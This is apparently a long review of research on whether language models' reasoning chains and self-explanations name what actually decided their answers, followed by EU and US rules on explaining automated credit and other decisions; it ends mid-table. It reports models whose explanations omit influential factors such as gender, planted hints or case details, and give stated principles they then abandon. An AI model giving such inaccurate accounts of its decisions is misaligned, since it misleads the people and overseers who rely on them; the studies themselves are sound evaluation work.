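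On a set of school mathematics problems, pruning cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On much harder competition problems, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. These results are good evidence that many reasoning steps on easy problems are unneeded. But both definitions refer to the *correct* answer, so a step that leads the model to a wrong answer cannot count as necessary, even though an auditor investigating a bad recommendation would want to find that step.

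### Removing one sentence, or showing only one

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use a simpler test that needs only a model's outputs. They split its reasoning into sentences and remove them one at a time. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also give the model each sentence on its own, and sufficiency is the share that still leads to the original answer. The table gives some of their results for judging whether film reviews are positive and for school mathematics. Developers have since released newer models.

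| Model | Sentiment, necessity | Sentiment, sufficiency | Mathematics, necessity | Mathematics, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion version | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty multiply necessity by (1 − sufficiency) to get a single score. They call reasoning "decorative" if it neither improves accuracy much nor contains many necessary steps, and "genuine" if it does both.

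Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it reasoned first. Yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time, so it fits neither description. Taken at face value, these results mean that Kimi needed written reasoning but rarely needed any particular step. The blood test and the heart trace followed the same pattern, since the pair was necessary but neither test was necessary on its own. This pattern is natural in written reasoning because later sentences often repeat earlier results.

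Calling reasoning "decorative" because it has low step necessity is risky, since redundant steps produce the same score. Basu and Chakraborty reject redundancy as an explanation for GPT-5.4's low score. They argue that if *k* independent routes lead to the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity can be at most 1/*k*. They conclude that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes. Two are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact.

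Another of their experiments fits the redundancy explanation quite well. They wrote artificial reviews with either one clear cue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Step necessity rose from 3% with one cue to 35% with conflicting cues for Claude, and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The model can also work out the answer again during the test. Both test prompts for sentiment include the full review, so a reasoning sentence shown "alone" still comes with all the original evidence. For the review "very, very slow", each of GPT-5.4's five sentences counted as sufficient, but the review would probably have been enough without them. A baseline with no reasoning sentence would show how much each sentence adds, similar to the empty-input correction that Carton and colleagues use for rationales.

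The same problem affects the results on medical exam questions, where Claude changed its answer after only 1.7% of removals. In one case, a sentence in its reasoning mentioned a patient's eosinophilia, a raised count of one type of white blood cell. Deleting that sentence presumably left the finding in the case description. It also left Claude's last sentence, which stated the diagnosis and the answer, so the model could have copied the answer from there.

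The combined score also falls as sufficiency rises, which is odd. If 80% of the sentences are necessary, the score is 0.72 when 10% are sufficient but only 0.08 when 90% are. A sentence that summed up the case well enough to justify the diagnosis would lower the score, even though a doctor might find it useful.

o4-mini's results look suspicious for a different reason. It had the full review and one of its own sentences, yet repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would have matched about half the time. Blank or unreadable replies could explain this, since they would count as changed answers in the removal test and as failures in the single-sentence test. Kimi's accuracy of 3% on sentiment without reasoning is also far below chance, which casts some doubt on its 94-point gain in mathematics.

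Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats for direct answers and concluded that formatting was not the cause, but even a model guessing a review's sentiment should be right about half the time. They did catch such an error in a news-topic task, where a program misread Claude's answers and put Claude's step necessity at 73% instead of 3.5%. Their conclusion that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes steps matter relies heavily on o4-mini, so it needs to be confirmed with checked replies.

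### Small groups of steps that are enough

Removing steps in groups avoids some of these difficulties. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of steps that were enough for a model to solve a mathematics problem. They used five models with up to 20 billion parameters and kept only problems that the model usually failed without reasoning, so the chain as a whole was necessary.

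They define the sufficiency of a group as the share of five sampled answers that are correct when the model sees the question and only those steps. This definition has a trivial solution. The sentence "The answer is 12" is sufficient because the model can copy it, but it explains nothing about how the model got there. They therefore also require "attainability", which measures how naturally the model would write the selected steps after reading the question:

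attainability = 1 − (*s* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

Here *s*, *f* and *a* are the perplexities of the selected steps, the full chain and the bare answer. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. If the selected steps have a perplexity of 3, the full chain 2 and the bare answer 12, attainability is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The bare answer scores 0. A group must reach 0.8 on both measures.

Nikankin and colleagues also deleted sentences that stated the answer or were sufficient alone, and cut each chain at the first point where it was sufficient. They then removed steps one by one, undoing any removal that took the group below either threshold. They compared three ways of choosing which steps to try first:

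| How the steps were ranked | Share of steps left at the end |
|---|---|
| Influence on later steps, measured inside the model | 18–31% |
| Random order | 22–33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgment after reading the chain | 31–43% |

Most of the steps could therefore be removed. Those that remained resemble the causes in Wright's NESS test because each is needed within a sufficient group, although the method always kept the last step. They are not necessary in the stronger sense that no other group would be sufficient. Random order produced groups almost as small as those from the best method, which suggests that many different groups can be sufficient.

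Removing steps by Gemini's ranking left larger groups of steps than removing them in random order, for every model and dataset. Part of the difference may come from the search method, because the random version considered every step for removal and took many more runs. Even so, a reader who could tell which steps the model needed should have done better than chance. The results cover only mathematics, where a chain of reasoning has a definite answer.

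### When does the answer stop changing?

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also used truncation in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut a reasoning chain after every sentence, made the model answer each time, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually rose in one large jump. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to a set of mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary.

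On average, the boundary was closer to the middle of the chain than to its end. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The text after the boundary often contained doubts and rechecks, which a reader could mistake for real deliberation. Before the boundary, models sometimes gave a different answer fairly high confidence and then revised it, so this part seemed to involve weighing alternatives.

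To test the two parts separately, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition problems. The table shows how often the original answer survived:

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier reasoning clearly mattered more, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. When the researchers corrupted the earlier part, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they corrupted the later part, they left the earlier part intact. The later part still affected the answers, since 28% of them changed when half of its numbers were wrong.

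The test shows what a model would answer if forced to stop, which may differ from its answer if allowed to continue. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later steps as useless, since they may adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions. They also trained detectors to stop reasoning near the boundary. On logic puzzles, one detector shortened the text by only 6% and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%, which would be hard to justify for a medical recommendation.

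### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had the model write 50 new continuations from each point in a reasoning chain, without deleting or corrupting any steps, and measured the share that reached the original final answer. A step's importance is the change in this share when the step is added. For example, if 26 of 50 continuations reach the answer before a step is added and 47 of 50 do afterwards, the step's importance is 0.42.

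In a geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences about possible mistakes that look almost equally important on the page. The first was about the set-up of the problem, and it did not change the chance of the model reaching its final answer. The second was about the coordinates of one point, where the model found a sign error, and it raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Steps with a large effect were rare. For Qwen3-1.7B with its extended thinking mode off, about 1.8% of steps changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked AI judges to find them, and the best scored only about a ninth of what noise in the measurements would allow. Training helped, but much more for chains that ended in a wrong answer:

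| Chain ended in | Trained judges' score | Highest score that noise would allow |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| A correct answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, like ERASER's AUPRC. Part of the advantage on wrong answers may be superficial, because the decisive step was often the one that stated the answer. The study tested AI judges, not people, and the chains came from small models. Still, the study, together with Gemini's poor ranking of steps, is fairly strong evidence that careful reading alone does not show which steps influenced the answer.

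A step with no measured importance can still be essential to the argument. Suppose a model must evaluate a long logical expression and always works out one part correctly. Writing that step doesn't change the model's chance of success, because the model would have written it anyway. But a reader checking the answer would still need the step, so measured importance is a poor guide to what a reader can skip.

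The measure can also show that an answer was settled before the reasoning began. When Qwen3-1.7B judged whether someone had behaved badly, 58% of its reasoning chains contained at least one influential step. That share fell to 15% when the prompt suggested a verdict.

### Harder tasks make the steps matter more

Du and colleagues found fewer influential steps in easier mathematics, and Lanham and colleagues had found that models relied less on their reasoning for easier sums. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested difficulty more directly. They took chains that led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the error carried through to a wrong answer on school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and harder reasoning puzzles (BBH):

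| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The kind of error does not explain the pattern. Changing numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics but 64.5% on hard arithmetic. Among the exam questions, which all had the same format, it ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The BBH figures are probably too high, because automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. People checked a random sample and found rates of 24% on BBH, 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K, so the order stayed the same.

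Scalena and colleagues found that the commitment boundary depended more on the model family than on problem difficulty. The two findings are compatible because Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, which removed many of the easiest cases.

The result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a model trained to reason, seems to conflict with Basu and Chakraborty's findings. They measured step necessity above 90% on GSM8K for larger versions of the model, but in Jia and Mu's test only 5.1% of errors carried through. This may be because Basu and Chakraborty removed a sentence and asked for the answer, whereas Jia and Mu let the model keep reasoning, which gave it a chance to correct the error.

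A low rate of carried errors can mean either that the model ignored its written reasoning or that it read the reasoning closely enough to catch the mistake. Jia and Mu used an AI judge to tell these cases apart, but the result depended on the judge's instructions. Under different instructions, the judge labelled from 4% to 89% of the same Gemma continuations, none of which carried the error through, as silently ignoring it.

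## Do explanations in plain words name what decided the answer?

Many systems answer first and then explain the answer in a sentence or two. Researchers treat such an explanation as a set of claims about what mattered, because they can't test it by deleting text. Deleting the explanation can't change an answer the model has already given. Testers also can't keep the explanation and delete the rest of the input, as they can with highlighted text, because the explanation is new text that describes the input in other words. To test sufficiency for the model, researchers check whether the answer stays the same on other inputs that fit the explanation. To test necessity, they change one factor in the input and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentioned that factor.

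### Other inputs that fit the explanation

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, propose a sufficiency test called SCSuff, short for self-consistent sufficiency. Suppose a bank's model flags a payment as fraud and explains that the amount was high and the location was far from the cardholder's home. The test then works as follows:

1. The model writes other payment records that could have the same explanation.
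2. It judges each new record in the same way as the original.
3. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one, using a measure from information theory.

The explanation is sufficient if

P(answer | original input) = average of P(answer | other input),

where the average covers the inputs that could have the same explanation. If the model gave the original payment a 0.95 probability of fraud and the new ones average 0.93, the explanation is close to sufficient. If they average 0.55, something that the explanation left out must have contributed, such as the time of night. The new records are complete, so the test avoids most of the unnatural fragments that deletion produces.

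Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which other inputs the tester considers. Suppose the model flags large, distant payments only when they happen at night. The explanation "the payment was large and distant" is sufficient at a bank where all such payments happen at night, because the model flags every one of them, but not at a bank where half of them happen during the day. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever inputs with the same explanation can lead to different answers, the explanation is sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient for another. An explanation is sufficient for every collection only if all inputs that fit it get the same answer, which is like the strict test that "great" failed because of "not great".

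Nguyen and colleagues let the model supply the inputs so that they would reflect how it interprets the explanation. They describe this as a favourable setting, yet the explanations were still generally insufficient. The scores were only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy or how uncertain its answers were. Where the researchers could also run tests for specific influences, the results agreed with the scores. The highest and lowest scores could also be predicted from the model's internal activations, which might eventually provide a warning that needs little computation.

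A good score would still leave some doubt. An explanation that merely restated the verdict, such as "this payment is clearly fraudulent", would probably score well too, because the model would write obvious frauds and flag them all. The payments the model writes as typical may also differ from those a bank receives.

Large models look better on other measures. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) covers 75 models and reports that faithfulness rose with size and performance. It measures whether explanations mention inserted words that affect the answer, which is closer to a test of necessity. A larger model could mention such words more often and still leave out too much for its explanation to be sufficient.

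An explanation may also fail to support the answer it accompanies. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé measured how strongly explanations supported or opposed the model's prediction. By this measure, more than 62% of the explanations were not consistent with the prediction. Further training improved consistency.

### How short can an explanation be?

In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) had seven models explain their answers to 2,590 school science questions, then rewrite each explanation to be 10–90% shorter. The researchers masked option letters and any answers copied into the explanations. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, read each question with an explanation and chose among four options. They define sufficiency as the probability that this model gives to the *correct*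 answer.

| What the small model saw | English, accuracy | English, "sufficiency" | Persian, accuracy | Persian, "sufficiency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.2% | 80.7% | 47.9% | 72.8% |
| Full explanation (range for seven models) | 85.0–90.7% | 81.8–87.3% | 69.2–82.6% | 66.1–79.2% |

Explanations raised the sufficiency score only a little in English, and in Persian the explanations from two of the seven models lowered it. But the baseline of 72.8% looks wrong. When the small model chooses a wrong option, the correct one can have a probability of at most 50%. With 47.9% accuracy, the average probability of the correct option therefore cannot exceed 73.9%. To reach 72.8%, the model would have to be nearly certain almost every time it was right, and give the correct option nearly as much probability as its own choice almost every time it was wrong. The accuracy figures are a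 safer guide, and they show a clear benefit from explanations.

Shorter explanations generally helped less, though the loss varied by model. When English explanations were cut by 90%, accuracy stayed above 84% with explanations from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini but fell below 75% with those from Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1.

This measures only whether an explanation is sufficient for a different reader to reach the correct answer. An accurate account of why the model made a mistake would score badly, while a textbook explanation unrelated to how the model reached its answer could score well. The study therefore helps someone decide how much text to show a user, but not whether the text describes the model's decision.

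### Influences that explanations leave out

One way to test necessity is to add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model is asked whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) equals 3 or 6, then asked again with a note that the suggested answer is 3. If the model switches from 6 to 3, the hint was necessary for the new answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with hidden cues in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Most of the frontier models in *Did the Model Use That?* rarely mentioned a user's suggestion even when it had affected their reply.

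An influential early study by Turpin and colleagues (2023) looked for social bias. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), it used ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence that could make either one slightly more plausible as the answer. Models sometimes made a biased choice and used the added details to justify it.

These tests find only the influences that researchers thought to look for. Matton and colleagues developed a broader method, in which a second model lists the factors in a question and rewrites the question with one factor changed or removed. They then calculate two numbers for each factor:

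- Effect: how much the model's answers change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its answers to the edited and original questions. It is zero if nothing changes, and the researchers average it over the edits.
- Mention rate: how often the model's explanations present the factor as a reason, across the original and edited questions.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two. It is high if the model mostly mentions the factors that affect its answers.

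In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better nurse from a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations often cited age and personal qualities but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Gender was therefore necessary for the usual choice.

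Explanations can also leave out why a model was cautious. Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, saying the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both models frequently chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. The question was still just as ambiguous, so the references to wealth had contributed to the refusals. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training is responsible.

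The medical results come from licensing exam questions. One was about a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused food. The model had to choose a long-term treatment.

| Factor removed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mention rate | GPT-4o, effect | GPT-4o, mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
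| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude never mentioned the factor with the largest effect, which is fairly good evidence of an omission. The other rows are harder to interpret because several details in the case point to an eating disorder and may be redundant. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when factors are correlated. An unmentioned factor with a large effect is therefore a clearer sign of unfaithfulness than a mentioned factor that has little effect alone.

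Average faithfulness on the medical questions was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. On the social questions, it was 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62. Each average comes from 30 questions and has a wide margin of error, so the ranking is uncertain. A high score doesn't make an explanation harmless. GPT-3.5 had the highest scores, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's, which more often hid the influence of safety measures.

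### Asking models for their most important factors

More recent models have the same difficulty when they only have to pick factors from a list. In the study on matching clients to financial advisors and rating risky prompts, Pawar and colleagues asked each model to name the three factors that had influenced it most. They told it to consider both whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether that factor alone would determine the outcome. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as well as GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning.

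| Result | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor was more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor was more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The last two rows make the advisor explanations look worse than they are, because they compare the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed details with the lowest-scoring of three named ones, and each score comes from at most three trials. On average, the three named details scored 0.584 for necessity, slightly above the 0.561 for the three highest-scoring unnamed details. The models' choices were therefore informative, but an explanation could still have left out a more important detail.

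In the risk task, models named attempts to bypass safety rules most often, although harmful requests affected their ratings more. They may have named what seemed most alarming instead of what affected their ratings most.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. The share of advisor explanations that omitted a more sufficient detail fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest level. Its ranking of the factors did not improve as steadily.

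Small differences in such tests may be noise. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs and can react to changes in spacing or punctuation. A changed answer after an edit therefore may not mean the edited fact mattered. Matton and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling 50 answers per question. *From Plausible to Actionable* also notes that asking for an explanation may itself affect the decision.

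### What would have changed the answer?

A doctor may find it more useful to ask what would have led to a different prediction. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. The model's explanation might be that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110.

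Such an explanation is *valid* if the model changes its prediction when someone enters the new value in a fresh conversation. It is *minimal* if no smaller change would have worked. Suppose the model's prediction changes at 130. An answer of 110 is valid but not minimal, because the man's blood pressure wouldn't have to fall that far. An answer of 133 is invalid.

To measure both properties, Mayne and colleagues used small datasets on income, house prices and heart disease that contained every possible combination of two to four features. They had seven models predict every case, which showed where each model's predictions changed. When the models could suggest any change, their explanations were usually valid but far from minimal. OpenAI's o3 was valid every time, but on the heart disease data it overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 50% of the dataset's full range. When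 asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

When the instructions asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, the models found an exact minimal change only 15% of the time, up from 3% without that instruction. Random variation doesn't explain the failures, because when the researchers reworded Llama 3.3 70B's income task in 50 ways, 91% of its invalid explanations remained invalid under every wording.

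A valid change resembles the answer-changing sets of Ignatiev and colleagues, because at least some of the altered values were jointly necessary for the original prediction. But a change that is much too large doesn't show which of the altered values mattered. For example, telling someone that a mansion would cost more than their house reveals little about how the model values houses.

Later results on validity are better for large models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the share of explanations that changed the prediction rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This gain did not come simply from edits that stayed closer to the original text, so it does not show that the problem of minimal changes is solved.

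### Do models stand by their own reasons?

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, instead asked models about the reasons they had given. Three Llama models and Ministral 8B judged whether online comments and other texts were toxic and listed their reasons. In a new conversation, the researchers showed each model the text and the reasons it had listed, and asked whether it needed any more reasons.

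In about 90% of cases or more, Llama 70B confirmed that its full list of reasons was enough. Llama 8B did so in roughly 40–60% of cases, but it usually added more reasons even right after answering that none were needed. Ministral never clearly confirmed that its reasons were enough, and often repeated its verdict instead of answering the question.

The researchers also tested individual reasons, using a different standard for each verdict. They argue that each reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient by itself, since one serious violation is enough, while each reason for calling it harmless should be necessary, since the text must be free of every kind of violation. All four models scored poorly on at least one standard. Even Llama 70B averaged only 0.06–0.14 for sufficiency and 0.03–0.07 for necessity, depending on the dataset (higher is better).

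The low scores for individual reasons are less worrying than they look. Two mildly hostile remarks could make a comment toxic together when neither would alone, and a model that answered accordingly would lose points. The scores also combine the content of the model's answers with its confidence in them. Most importantly, the test records the model's assessment of its own reasons and never changes the text to see whether the verdict depends on them. Llama 70B's consistency therefore does not show that its reasons produced its verdicts, though Llama 8B's contradictions are still a defect.

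### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Hint tests are becoming less useful because newer models are harder to mislead. If a hint doesn't change the model's answer, the explanation has no influence to report. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar cases.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five other models saw the first case and its answer, then predicted the answer to the second, both with and without the explanation. The score is

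(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. The average was 0.43 on diabetes cases but only 0.06 on moral dilemmas.

This is good evidence that explanations contain useful information, but less of it comes from self-knowledge than the scores suggest. The researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer, and the substitutes achieved 88–95% of the original scores. So most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply from the case and the answer. The original explanations' remaining advantage was small but appeared in all five model families.

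Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

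Such cases did not usually involve hidden social bias. When the models predicted income, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to describe how they had used relevant facts. That is a more innocent failure than hiding a bias, but a loan officer who relied on the explanation would be misled either way.

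## What do laws and regulators require an explanation to show?

The main EU and US rules on explaining automated decisions require "meaningful information", "main elements", "principal reasons" or a "basis" that a professional can review. They don't mention sufficient or necessary evidence. Some of these phrases concern grounds sufficient to justify the decision to a reader, while others concern the factors that affected it, which is closer to asking what was necessary for the model's output. An explanation can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a good reason to refuse a loan may not be the reason the scoring system refused it.

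### The Austrian phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

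According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The central passage of the ruling, quoted by the consumer organisation BEUC in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), requires the company to explain the "procedure and principles" that produced the result of the "actual" profiling. A general account of credit scoring would therefore not be enough, and presumably neither would a plausible reason that played no part in CK's result. The Court also held that handing over a complex formula does not count as a clear explanation.

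The Court added that a company could make its explanation clear enough by telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This comes closest, of all the rules covered here, to a test of necessity for the model, because it describes a counterfactual edit. But the Court offered it as one acceptable way to explain a decision and did not require it in every case.

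The remark also doesn't specify how many items may change at once or by how much. If CK had two unpaid bills on file and either was enough for a refusal, the company could truthfully tell her that removing either one alone would have changed nothing. It could also tell her, perhaps truthfully, that she would have passed with ten times her income. This would be no more useful than the oversized changes language models suggested when Mayne and colleagues asked them what would have altered their own predictions.

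Whether the company must also *justify* its decision is a matter of interpretation. The ruling requires the company to explain how the result came about, but the purpose is to let people challenge the result, which may take more than that explanation. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that a person's other rights determine what an explanation must contain. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the company used. Neither right requires the company to show that its factors are good predictors of unpaid bills.

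Companies often object that their scoring methods are trade secrets. A company that does so must inform an authority or court, which weighs the interests of both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements". The deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank) must provide the explanation. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

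The right under Article 86 covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes employment, education and credit scoring, which the law firm Freshfields mentions, and the administration of justice. Medical devices come under Annex I instead, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, so a patient will often not have this right. But Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so it might cover an assistant that advises on admitting people with chest pain.

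The first demand, about the role of the AI system, concerns the system's influence on the deployer's decision, whereas erasure tests measure the influence of evidence on the system. A loan officer might follow the system's advice automatically, or might have refused the same person without it. In the Act's introductory notes, the right covers decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out. The article itself uses only the phrase "on the basis of", so it is unclear whether the right covers a decision in which the output played a smaller part.

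The second demand could mean either kind of evidence, because the article doesn't say whether "main elements" are the facts that changed the decision or the grounds that justify it. BEUC, a consumer group that was asking for official guidelines, argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling should guide the interpretation, because both laws use the word "meaningful". It wants deployers to disclose the specific data used and how they led to the outcome. This reading is reasonable, but it isn't settled law. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, so the GDPR may take its place in many credit cases.

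### Does Article 86 apply yet?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the general date of 2 August 2026, so read literally, the right it grants already applies.

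It may have little effect for now. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply. A rejected applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring.

The bank could also rely on an amended provision on older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before the rules in Chapter III take effect, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps using an old scoring system without significantly changing its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. All of this is interpretation, and a court may read the wording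 differently.

### Credit refusals in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is more specific. A lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. It may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

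The lender doesn't have to justify the factors it discloses. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if the scoring system used it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant could receive a compliant notice and still not know what would have changed the result, which is the information the CJEU suggested giving.

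Several provisions guard against reasons that could explain a refusal but did not cause it. If an application passes the automated scoring but fails a loan officer's review, the reasons must come from the review, even if the scoring considered the same factors. If the scoring result falls into a grey area and the officer then refuses credit, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that had enough information to decide, and refused on that basis, may not give an incomplete application as the reason. The lender must also give its own reasons for refusing, not just list the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score.

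Some systems automatically refuse applicants because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and the lender must then disclose that fact. This is the only case in which the commentary requires a reason that was sufficient by itself for the refusal. In other cases, several weaker factors may together lead to the refusal, and the commentary advises that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

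In November 2025 the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B on matters such as indirect discrimination and special-purpose lending programmes, but not to the section on reasons for refusal.

### An invented refusal

The commentary accepts two methods for choosing the principal reasons in a scoring system, and any other method that produces substantially similar results. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

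Suppose a lender requires 100 points out of 130, and an applicant scores 65:

| Factor | Maximum | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 22 | 34 | 12 | 30 | 8 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 12 | 22 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
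| Savings | 20 | 15 | 17 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
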